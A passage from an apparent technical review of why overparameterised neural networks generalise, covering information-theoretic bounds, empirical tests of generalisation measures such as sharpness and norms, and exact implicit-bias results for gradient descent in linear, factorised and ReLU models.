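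Their remedy is to ask only which examples the algorithm trained on. Draw n pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The other is a "ghost" that training never sees. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, measures how much the trained weights reveal about the coin tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. It is at most one bit (0.69 units) per pair. The bound becomes

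expected gap ≤ √( 2 · CMI / n )

and for a model with no training errors, the expected test error is at most 3 · CMI / n. If k of the n examples are enough to determine the trained model, CMI is at most k · ln(2n). For k = 100 and n = 50,000, the second formula then limits the error of an interpolating solution to about 7%.

For networks that fit their training data, a short calculation shows how tight these formulas can be. Such a network makes mistakes only on ghosts, so each mistake shows which member of the pair it trained on. CMI is therefore at least one bit for each expected mistake on the ghosts. The table applies this bound to the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, assuming its measured error is typical.

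| Labels | Measured gap | Least possible CMI per example | Lowest value of the square-root bound | Lowest value of the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 14.2 points | 0.14 bits | 44% | 30% |
| Random | 90.2 points | 0.90 bits | 112% | 188% |

The true values may be much higher, because the weights can reveal training examples in ways other than through mistakes. Nobody can reliably estimate the information in millions of weights, so later versions of CMI measure only what the network's predictions or losses reveal. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) uses such measures to obtain tighter bounds than earlier ones in the same setting, and cites experiments in which information-theoretic bounds track the generalisation of modern networks. Bazinet and colleagues agree that CMI bounds tend to be non-vacuous for stochastic gradient descent,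 but object that the bounds either hold only on average or limit the error on the ghosts instead of the true error. Computing the bounds also requires labelled ghosts, which could be used to measure the test error directly.

### Limits in convex problems

Convex problems are a cleaner test, because theorists know the best achievable error up to constants and can check whether a bound reaches it. In the standard setting, the loss is convex with slopes of at most 1 but need not be smooth, and the weights lie in a ball of fixed size. One pass of stochastic gradient descent then comes within about 1/√n of the lowest possible test loss for any number of weights, even one much larger than n.

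Full-batch gradient descent (GD) can generalise much worse than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (2021), Idan Amir, Tomer Koren and Roi Livni proved that GD can overfit by a constant amount after the same number of steps as SGD. SGD needs about 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the best test loss, while GD can need about 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and 100 million steps, ignoring constants. Adding a penalty on the weights leaves the result essentially unchanged.

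The fourth power comes from the stability argument. Near a kink, two nearby runs can have opposite gradients, so even a step on the same loss function can separate them. The squared distance between them grows by at most 4α² per step, so after T steps the distance is at most 2α√T. Keeping this near ε requires α√T to be of order ε, but bringing the training loss within ε of its minimum requires αT to be at least of order 1/ε. Both conditions hold only if T is at least of order 1/ε⁴. Amir and colleagues show that a better proof could not remove this requirement.

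Livni (2024) found in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that full-batch gradient descent with common settings can have a generalisation error of order d/n + 1/√n, where d is the number of weights. This is no better than the worst method that minimises the training loss. Gradient descent therefore does not inherently protect against overfitting. In stochastic convex optimisation, the protection depends on the step size, the number of steps and the use of fresh examples.

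Information-theoretic bounds can fail even when training succeeds. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2023) show that bounds based on mutual information, conditional mutual information (CMI) and PAC-Bayes cannot establish the best possible rate for gradient descent. Analysing a surrogate, made by adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, does not remove this limitation.

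In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) showed that the problem extends from gradient descent to every accurate algorithm. They constructed convex problems in which any algorithm that comes within ε of the best test loss has a CMI of at least order 1/ε². Learning to that accuracy takes about 1/ε² examples, so an algorithm that uses no more data than it needs has a CMI proportional to n. The square-root bound then stays constant, although the true gap shrinks towards zero. In some of these problems, an adversary who sees the trained model can identify a substantial fraction of its training examples.

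These are worst-case constructions, and gradient descent may do far better on photographs or text. Even so, they show that a model that reveals much of its training set may still generalise as well as any model can.

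## Tests of whether the quantities in bounds predict test error

Even a vacuous bound may contain a quantity that tracks test error. To check, researchers train many networks, compute the quantity for each and compare it with the measured generalisation gap. They call such a quantity a generalisation measure, whether it comes from a theorem or from an observation.

### Ranking thousands of networks

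*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of this kind, covering about 40 measures and more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Its main experiment used CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Three values per setting gave 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. Each run stopped when the training loss reached 0.01 rather than after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

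To score a measure, they compared its ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalisation gap, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs of networks ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a reversed ranking scores −1. A measure that scores 0.5 ranks three out of four pairs correctly.

The overall score can overstate how well a measure predicts the gap. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection, so a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this average, which they call Ψ.

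| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
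| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| True gap with random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The best measure was a form of sharpness. To compute it, one finds the change to the weights that most increases the training error, with each weight's change limited to a fixed proportion of its size. The measure is high if a small proportion is enough to raise the training error to 10%. It scored higher on Ψ than the true gap plus random noise of about 2 percentage points, but the noisy gap did much better across all pairs.

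The spectral-norm bound, which resembles the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, ranked networks the wrong way round for all seven settings and did worst for depth, with a score of −0.91. More dropout usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Networks that ended farther from their starting weights tended to have smaller gaps, although many bounds grow with that distance. Networks that took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 also tended to have smaller gaps, although stability bounds grow with the number of steps.

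Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only fairly small convolutional networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers.

### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging because, they argue, a theory should be judged by its worst prediction within the range it claims to cover. Suppose a measure always ranks networks correctly in 90 out of 100 kinds of comparison and always incorrectly in the other ten. Its average score would be 0.8, far above anything in the table. But if all ten failures involved going from four layers to five, the measure would clearly be missing something about depth.

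In their own experiment, they varied learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset. An "environment" consists of two combinations of settings that differ in one respect, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks from different random seeds for each combination, then compared every network from one combination with every network from the other, which gives 100 pairs per environment. The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure ranks the two networks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation gaps differ more. They discarded comparisons in which the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

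Across more than 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 100% in at least one environment, so none was better than chance in the worst case. The test is severe because one bad environment is enough to fail it, and Dziugaite and colleagues use it mainly to find out where each measure fails.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some norm-based measures failed for shallow, narrow networks, where they rose with the size of the training set, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found elsewhere. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when the number of layers rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. The effect of width was hard to test because width barely changed the gap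 between training and test error, so only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the noise filter.

The two studies also disagree about depth on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted depth's effect on test error well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance, even on average. Most networks in the first study used dropout, and none in the second did. A measure's score therefore depends partly on which networks the researchers chose to train.

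### Sharpness and the rescaling argument

Sharpness scored best, and many explanations of deep learning rely on it. A minimum of the training loss is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if it raises the loss only a little. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the greatest curvature in any direction. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better because their weights don't need to be specified precisely. In 2016, Keskar and others reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and higher test error.

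Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that this kind of sharpness can change while the function stays the same. The smallest example has two weights and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

Multiplying w₁ by a positive number α and dividing w₂ by α leaves every output unchanged. With a single training example, whose input and target are both 1, half the squared error is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² for positive weights. Every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 therefore fits the example exactly, and all such pairs compute the same function. At these points, the Hessian of the loss has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂².

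| w₁ | w₂ | Sharpness | Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 10,000 | 50 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick works for ReLU networks in general. For any minimum with some curvature, other weights compute the same function but have an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. In deeper networks, the trick can increase many eigenvalues at once. Measuring the volume of the flat region does not help either, because that volume is infinite for every nontrivial minimum. In the example, the region with low loss has infinite area because the valley along w₁w₂ = 1 is infinitely long.

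The argument shows that sharpness is a property of the weights where training ends, not of the function they compute, so it cannot determine test error by itself. Sharpness may still be informative about the networks people train, since ordinary training may rarely end at weights as lopsided as 100 and 0.01. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found in practice, the flatter ones have tended to generalise better.

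Changing each weight in proportion to its size repairs the measure. If w₁ becomes w₁(1 + a) and w₂ becomes w₂(1 + b), their product becomes (1 + a)(1 + b) from any starting point on the valley floor, so all three rows of the table have the same sharpness, 2. The best measure in Jiang and colleagues' study is of this type. The repair handles rescaling but not every way of rewriting a network's parameters. Dinh and colleagues show that a suitable curved change of coordinates can make one minimum flatter and another sharper without affecting any prediction.

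### When sharper networks do better

Even the repaired measures predict much less well across a wider range of networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Maksym Andriushchenko and others found a clear positive correlation between sharpness and test error in some groups of models, such as residual networks (which add shortcuts between layers) trained on CIFAR-10 with particular kinds of data augmentation. The correlation disappeared across all the models together, and for vision transformers it was much weaker even within groups. They advise against blanket statements such as "flatter minima generalize better".

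Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that whether flatness correlates positively or negatively with test error depends on what makes the networks differ. They measured flatness by moving the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, and recording how far they could move them before the training loss exceeded a threshold. From these distances they estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each network.

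They then compared networks trained on 60 handwritten digits from MNIST with networks trained on all 60,000, measuring the loss on the same 60 digits. Both kinds of network fit these digits. The networks trained on the full set were sharper, yet their test accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for the others. This difference in sharpness does not depend on the volume formula, because the average and shortest distances to the threshold were also smaller for the more accurate networks.

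The same pattern appeared when they measured each network on its own training data. On MNIST, the largest distance fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so ten times as much data reduced it by about a third while test accuracy rose. This result is compatible with PAC-Bayes bounds, which divide their complexity term by the number of examples and can therefore fall even as the flat region shrinks. But it means flatness alone cannot explain why more data improves test accuracy.

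On a fixed training set, Fan and colleagues found the familiar link between flatter minima and better accuracy. Smaller batches produced both, as did sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a version of gradient descent that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set made minima sharper and accuracy worse, so sharp minima can be among the worst solutions as well as the best.

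Fan and colleagues found another exception when they trained small networks for longer on addition-like problems in which numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12. With a third of all possible problems used for training, extending the run from 500 to 5,000 passes hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The volume shrank as the network moved from a flat solution that memorised to a sharper one that generalised.

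The volume estimates are crude because, in a space with so many dimensions, the largest distance dominates the result. The differences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were large enough that this didn't matter much, and the ranking was the same with only 50 directions. On the arithmetic task, the estimates varied about as much between random seeds as between amounts of training data.

### Small changes to training

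A measure that captures why networks generalise should stay roughly the same when a change to training barely affects test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested this with the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the results over all routes. The path norm stays the same when one layer's weights are scaled up and the next layer's are scaled down to compensate, and it was the best of the norms in Jiang and colleagues' study.

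Researchers trained a 50-layer network on FashionMNIST with different amounts of data. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was above 100,000 for small training sets and fell by four orders of magnitude as they grew. Test error barely differed between the three optimiser settings.

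The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data. It declined slowly under stochastic gradient descent and rose about a hundredfold over the run with Adam, while test error remained similar. As Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels, the path norm rose with one Adam learning rate and fell with another that differed by a factor of ten.

They suggest an explanation from linear regression, where one can choose which norm the fitted solution minimises. This choice affects whether some other norm of that solution keeps growing or levels off as the amount of data increases. A norm's growth may therefore be informative about the optimiser's implicit bias but not about test error.

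PAC-Bayes measures were less sensitive to the optimiser. However, a standard one gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the network's error differed greatly between them. Such measures also tended not to reflect the effect of corrupted labels. Dziugaite and Roy's divergence did respond strongly to random labels, but the search used to calculate it takes too much computing time to repeat for thousands of networks.

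Zhang and Louis also examined the 2022 compression bounds. The size of the compressed network hardly changed with the amount of data or between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound tracked test error mainly because the compressed network made many training errors, which became more frequent as the training set grew. The nearly constant size is partly expected, because whoever computes the bound chooses how many values training can adjust, and this largely determines the compressed size. Even so, a bound can come closer to the test error because the compressed network makes training errors, without measuring how much the original network learned.

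Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function training selects. They object only when a measure changes while predictions and test error stay essentially fixed. Their experiments with Adam do not fully meet that condition, because two networks with the same test error can still make different mistakes. In the same paper, they prove that for networks whose outputs do not depend on the overall scale of the weights, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially rising learning rate and a suitable weight decay schedule. These two runs meet the condition exactly, since they make identical predictions at every step, but the weights in one can be larger by orders of magnitude.

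A stable measure is not necessarily useful. Parameter counts scored best on Zhang and Louis's index of stability, but in Jiang and colleagues' study they ranked networks the wrong way round. Zhang and Louis prefer the earlier bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis, which uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. On two-class versions of the three datasets, this bound was close to the measured errors and ranked the datasets correctly. Louis helped to devise it, so he is not a neutral judge. Because the bound ignores the optimiser, it is stable by construction but cannot support any claim about what the optimiser contributes.

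### Cause, effect or by-product

A quantity that predicts test error may be a cause of good generalisation, or something else may change both the quantity and the error. Random labels raise both a network's norms and its test error, so the two would rise together even if norms had no influence on error. The quantity may also be a by-product of one optimiser, and its correlation with test error can then vanish under another. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, write that the causal relevance of flatness "remains debated".

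Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these cases by testing how much a measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are known. The relative sharpness measure again did best, but it removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty. The spectral-norm bound scored higher than most others because this test ignores whether a measure rises or falls as the gap grows. The test also cannot rule out a common cause among the settings it leaves unknown.

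Intervening on the quantity is more informative. Rescaling the weights changes raw norms and raw sharpness without changing any prediction, so neither can be a cause of test error in its own right. Training with SAM, which looks for flatter minima, often improves accuracy, but SAM may also change other things. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three situations in two-layer networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest models fail to generalise, and so do the models that sharpness-minimising algorithms find. In the third, some of the flattest models fail to generalise, but the algorithms still find ones that do. Flatness alone cannot explain this third result, so the algorithms must also select for some other property.

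Supporting a claim that training is biased towards flat solutions also requires looking at solutions that training does not find. Fan and colleagues provide one such comparison by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. The resulting networks still fit the original data, but ordinary training on that data does not find them, and they typically occupy much less volume. Part of the difference comes from fitting more examples, since adding correctly labelled examples also shrinks the volume, but adding the same number of wrongly labelled ones shrinks it more.

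## Exact results on which solution gradient descent reaches

For a few simple models, mathematicians can work out exactly which interpolating solution gradient descent reaches. Such a result describes training itself, unlike a generalisation bound. The solution depends heavily on where training starts and how the parameters encode the function, even when the data and the functions the model can represent stay the same.

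### The nearest solution in linear regression

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the input's coordinates, each multiplied by its weight in w. The model is usually overparameterised when it has more weights than examples. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and minimises the squared error, it reaches the interpolating solution (one that fits every training example exactly) with the smallest sum of squared weights, and so the smallest Euclidean norm.

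For an example with input x and target y, the gradient of half the squared error is (w·x − y)x, which is a multiple of x. Every update therefore adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the final weights w* are a combination of those inputs. Any other interpolating solution can be written as w* + v, where v is not zero. Both solutions fit every example, so v is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w*. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of w* + v is the squared length of w* plus that of v, so every other interpolating solution is longer than w*.

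From any other starting point, the same argument applies to the change in the weights, and gradient descent reaches the interpolating solution nearest to that point. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove this version in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, and add that training converges if the step sizes stay below a limit set by the inputs and do not shrink to zero.

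Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 2. The weights fit it whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, so (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8) are all interpolating solutions. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.4), then to (0.3, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7), halving the remaining error each time. It approaches (0.4, 0.8), whose squared weights add up to 0.8, compared with 1 for (0, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). If it started at (1, 0), it would approach (1.2, 0.4) instead.

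### The same functions with different parameters

Gradient descent reaches a different solution if each weight is written as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and training adjusts the u's and v's instead. The model can still represent exactly the same functions, because any pair (w₁, w₂) can be written this way. If all four parameters start at the same small positive number α, both weights start at zero, and training on the same example ends near (0, 1). For a new input (3, 1), this solution predicts 1, while the one found by adjusting the weights directly predicts 2.

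The reason is that the gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so a parameter grows faster the larger it already is. The calculation is easiest under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters then follow

uᵢ = α e^(k xᵢ/2) and vᵢ = α e^(−k xᵢ/2), so wᵢ = α² (e^(k xᵢ) − e^(−k xᵢ))

where k starts at zero and grows until the model fits the example. The second coordinate of the input is twice the first, so w₂ grows roughly as e^(2k) and w₁ only as e^k. If α is tiny, k has to become large before the weights reach a useful size, and by then w₂ is far ahead. If α is large, a small k is enough, and the weights grow almost in the ratio 1 to 2. Solving w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 for k gives the end of training.

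| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.02 |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved a general theorem for this model with any number of weights and examples. If gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the interpolating solution that minimises

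Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

For large α, the ratios wᵢ/α² are small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q is nearly proportional to the sum of squared weights. For very small α, Q is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 for (0, 1) and 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). The theorem also gives the selected solution at every starting scale between these extremes.

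A moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest sum of squares, but getting close to the smallest sum of absolute weights may require an exponentially small α. If the training input were (1.8, 2) instead of (1, 2), the first weight would end near α^0.2 rather than near α, and bringing it down to 0.01 would require an α of about 10^(−10). Woodworth and colleagues suggest that experiments often fail to reach the small-α limit because training from a small enough α would take too much computing time. They also show that multiplying more parameters together, which corresponds to a deeper network, brings the model closer to this limit at a given scale.

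Minimising the sum of absolute weights tends to give solutions in which most weights are zero. If only r of d weights matter and the inputs are Gaussian, gradient descent from a very small start can learn the rule from on the order of r·ln d examples. From a large start, it needs on the order of d. For 10 relevant weights out of 10,000, r·ln d is about 92, ignoring constants. The advantage of a small start depends on the correct rule, however. If that rule is (0.4, 0.8) in the worked example, gradient descent finds it from the large start but not from the small one.

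*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* criticises explanations that skip this step. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models with a small generalisation gap. Newer accounts call a single selected model simple because it has a low norm or a short description, but no theorem connects such a property with generalisation without an assumption about the data. The objection applies to the worked example, where both solutions minimise a reasonable measure of size.

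Sparsity does not always help on real data either. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, recount an experiment in which researchers trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with variants of stochastic gradient descent that favour different norms in linear models. The variant associated with the sum of absolute weights, which favours sparsity, did worse than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The best variant minimises the sum of the tenth powers of the weights in a linear model, which mainly penalises the largest weights.

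Until recently, most exact results for such models assumed gradient flow. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended them to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent for deep diagonal linear networks, in which each weight is a product of any number of parameters or a difference of two such products. The final weights solve the same kind of minimisation problem as under gradient flow, but with slightly shifted starting values. The shift is at most proportional to the largest step size. For full-batch training, the theorem assumes squared error, data that the model can fit exactly, equal starting values in all layers, and small steps.

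The limit on step size is cautious. In the worked example with wᵢ = uᵢ² and α = 0.01, the paper's condition for a fixed step size allows steps of up to about 0.0004, but gradient descent near (0, 1) stays stable for steps up to 0.125. The paper's experiments also indicate that the condition is stricter than necessary. Measurements of training address the separate question of how real networks behave with large steps.

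Noise from random batches can further bias which solution training reaches. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) studies a weight of the form w = uv. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, but each step of stochastic gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where η is the step size and g is the slope of the batch's loss with respect to w. Unequal pairs such as (100, 0.01) therefore drift towards equal size. The drift is slow, taking about 10,000 steps to reduce u² − v² to 37% of its starting value when η = 0.01 and g = 1. It stops once the model fits every example, because g is then zero.

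Aladrah and colleagues also used this mechanism in reverse, designing a parameterisation that draws weights towards −1 and +1 without any penalty in the objective. It did as well as a tuned explicit penalty in a simulated physics problem. Their calculation of the preference assumes that predictions change much faster than the imbalance does.

### Classification and the largest margin

Squared error can reach zero at finite weights, but the logistic loss usually used for classification cannot. For an example with margin m, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. This is why the weights never stop growing under gradient descent, though only their direction determines the predicted class.

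Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the direction of the weight vector converges to that of the support vector machine, which has the largest margin for its length. When margins are large, the size of an example's contribution to the gradient is close to e^(−m), where m is its margin. An example with a margin of 5 therefore contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10. As training goes on, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and the weight vector becomes a combination of those examples alone, as in the maximum-margin solution.

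The theorem describes the weights after t steps as

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets, the remainder stays bounded. The result holds for any starting point and any constant step size below a limit, provided that some flat boundary through the origin separates the classes. Unlike in regression, the start has no influence on the final direction.

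The weights approach the maximum-margin direction very slowly, however. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only in proportion to 1/ln t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops by a factor of 1,000 and the distance only by half. Soudry and colleagues think this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier long after its training errors have disappeared. The average loss on held-out examples may rise over the same period, because larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes, even if there are fewer of them.

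The result also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that methods with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, have a different implicit bias. If each step changes only the weight that lowers the loss fastest, training leads to the largest margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights rather than their Euclidean length.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the analysis to networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all parameters are multiplied by a positive number c. ReLU networks with L layers have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to the units' inputs). The natural quantity for these networks is the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by the length of the parameter vector raised to the power L.

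Lyu and Li assume that the loss has an exponential tail and that it eventually falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and it approaches the true normalised margin. Any direction the parameters keep returning to satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. A point can satisfy these conditions without being a maximum, so the theorem does not show that training finds the largest possible margin. It also does not show that the direction converges, and Lyu and Li construct a smooth function on which the direction circles forever.

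For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only gradient flow, because the version with finite steps requires smooth units. In an experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 after the same number of passes. By then the training loss was below 10^(−800), far lower than in any ordinary training run, so networks in practice do not come near the limit that the theorem describes.

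Because the margin is divided by the length of the parameters, rather than by some measure of the function, what the network learns depends on how it is parameterised. In the difference-of-squares model, the smallest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² that produces a given weight wᵢ is |wᵢ|, so maximising the normalised margin also maximises the margin relative to the sum of absolute weights. In a plain linear model, the same rule maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights.

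### Matrices for which no norm works

These results encouraged the hope that training always minimises some norm, and that theorists only have to find the right one for each architecture. The standard test is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table from the observed ones. The observed entries are the training data, and the missing entries are the test data. One writes the table as a product of two square matrices, W = W₂W₁, and runs gradient descent on both factors from small initial values.

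The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors along its main directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Suriya Gunasekar and others noticed in 2017 that gradient descent on the factors tends to find matrices of low rank, even though nothing constrains the rank. They conjectured that it minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and the matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute weights.

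Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the conjecture on 100 by 100 tables of rank 5 or 10. With many observed entries, gradient descent reached the table with the smallest nuclear norm, but in that case this is also the true table, so any method that recovers the true table would reach it. With few observed entries, gradient descent found tables with a larger nuclear norm than the minimum but fewer substantial singular values, and these were closer to the true table. Using three factors instead of two strengthened the effect.

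Arora and colleagues proved that the special case in which the conjecture was known to hold extends to factorisations of any depth, so the existing theory gives no reason for three factors to differ from two. They found a better explanation by following the singular values during training. With N factors, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. Other things being equal, a singular value of 1 grows 10 times as fast as one of 0.1 with two factors, about 22 times as fast with three and about 32 times as fast with four. Large singular values therefore grow faster while small ones stay near zero. This explanation describes the training path and does not require the endpoint to minimise anything.

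Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then settled the matter with a table of two rows and two columns. Three entries are known, and the top-left entry z is missing:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | z | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Minimising any norm keeps z within a bounded range, and the nuclear norm is smallest at z = 0, where both singular values are 1. At z = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and at z = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01. Every completed table has rank 2, but it gets closer to rank 1 in relative terms as z grows, so moving closer to rank 1 requires a larger norm.

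Razin and Cohen proved that when gradient flow starts from random factors balanced in size, all norms grow towards infinity with probability at least one half. By the growth rule for singular values, a singular value that starts above zero never reaches zero in finite time, so the determinant of the table (the top-left entry times the bottom-right, minus the product of the other two) keeps its initial sign. Every exact solution has a determinant of −1, so if the determinant starts positive, training can approach a perfect fit only if the absolute value of z grows without limit. Once each known entry is within 0.001 of its target, for example, that absolute value must be at least 998.

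No norm can account for this behaviour. Razin and Cohen propose that gradient descent minimises rank rather than a norm, and in experiments they found a similar preference for low rank in tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of non-linear network. This is still a hypothesis for the networks people normally train. The preference may not require gradient descent, since drawing the factors at random can also produce tables of low rank, as the experiments in the next section show.

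### A single ReLU unit

The search for a quantity that gradient descent implicitly minimises fails even for a single ReLU unit. During training, an example affects the weights only while it is active, meaning that the unit's input w·x is above zero. If the set of active examples stops changing, the rest of training is linear regression on those examples, and gradient descent reaches the solution nearest to the weights at the moment the set stopped changing. But which examples stay active depends on the whole path up to then.

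Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed in 2021 that this dependence on the path can rule out any general description of the endpoint. Their counterexample has three training examples in three dimensions. According to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Vardi and Shamir also found that the unit ends at most twice as far from its starting weights as the nearest solution, which limits how badly the least-norm rule can fail. For units that respond at least slightly to negative inputs, such as leaky ReLUs, every example stays active and the least-norm rule holds.

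Lai and colleagues found that the failure nearly disappears when random inputs have very many dimensions. Such inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so fitting one example hardly affects the others. With high probability, a single unit fits all the positive labels exactly and becomes inactive on the examples with negative labels. In a model with two units of opposite sign, one unit fits the positive labels and the other fits the negative ones. These results hold for any labels whose sizes lie between fixed limits.

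The assumptions are strong. If all input coordinates vary equally, the number of dimensions must exceed a constant greater than 1 times the square of the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, that is more than 2.5 billion dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Only the weights inside the units change during training, the step size must lie in a narrow range, and every training example must be active at the start. In simulations with a random start, some examples with positive labels started inactive and stayed inactive, and training never fitted them.

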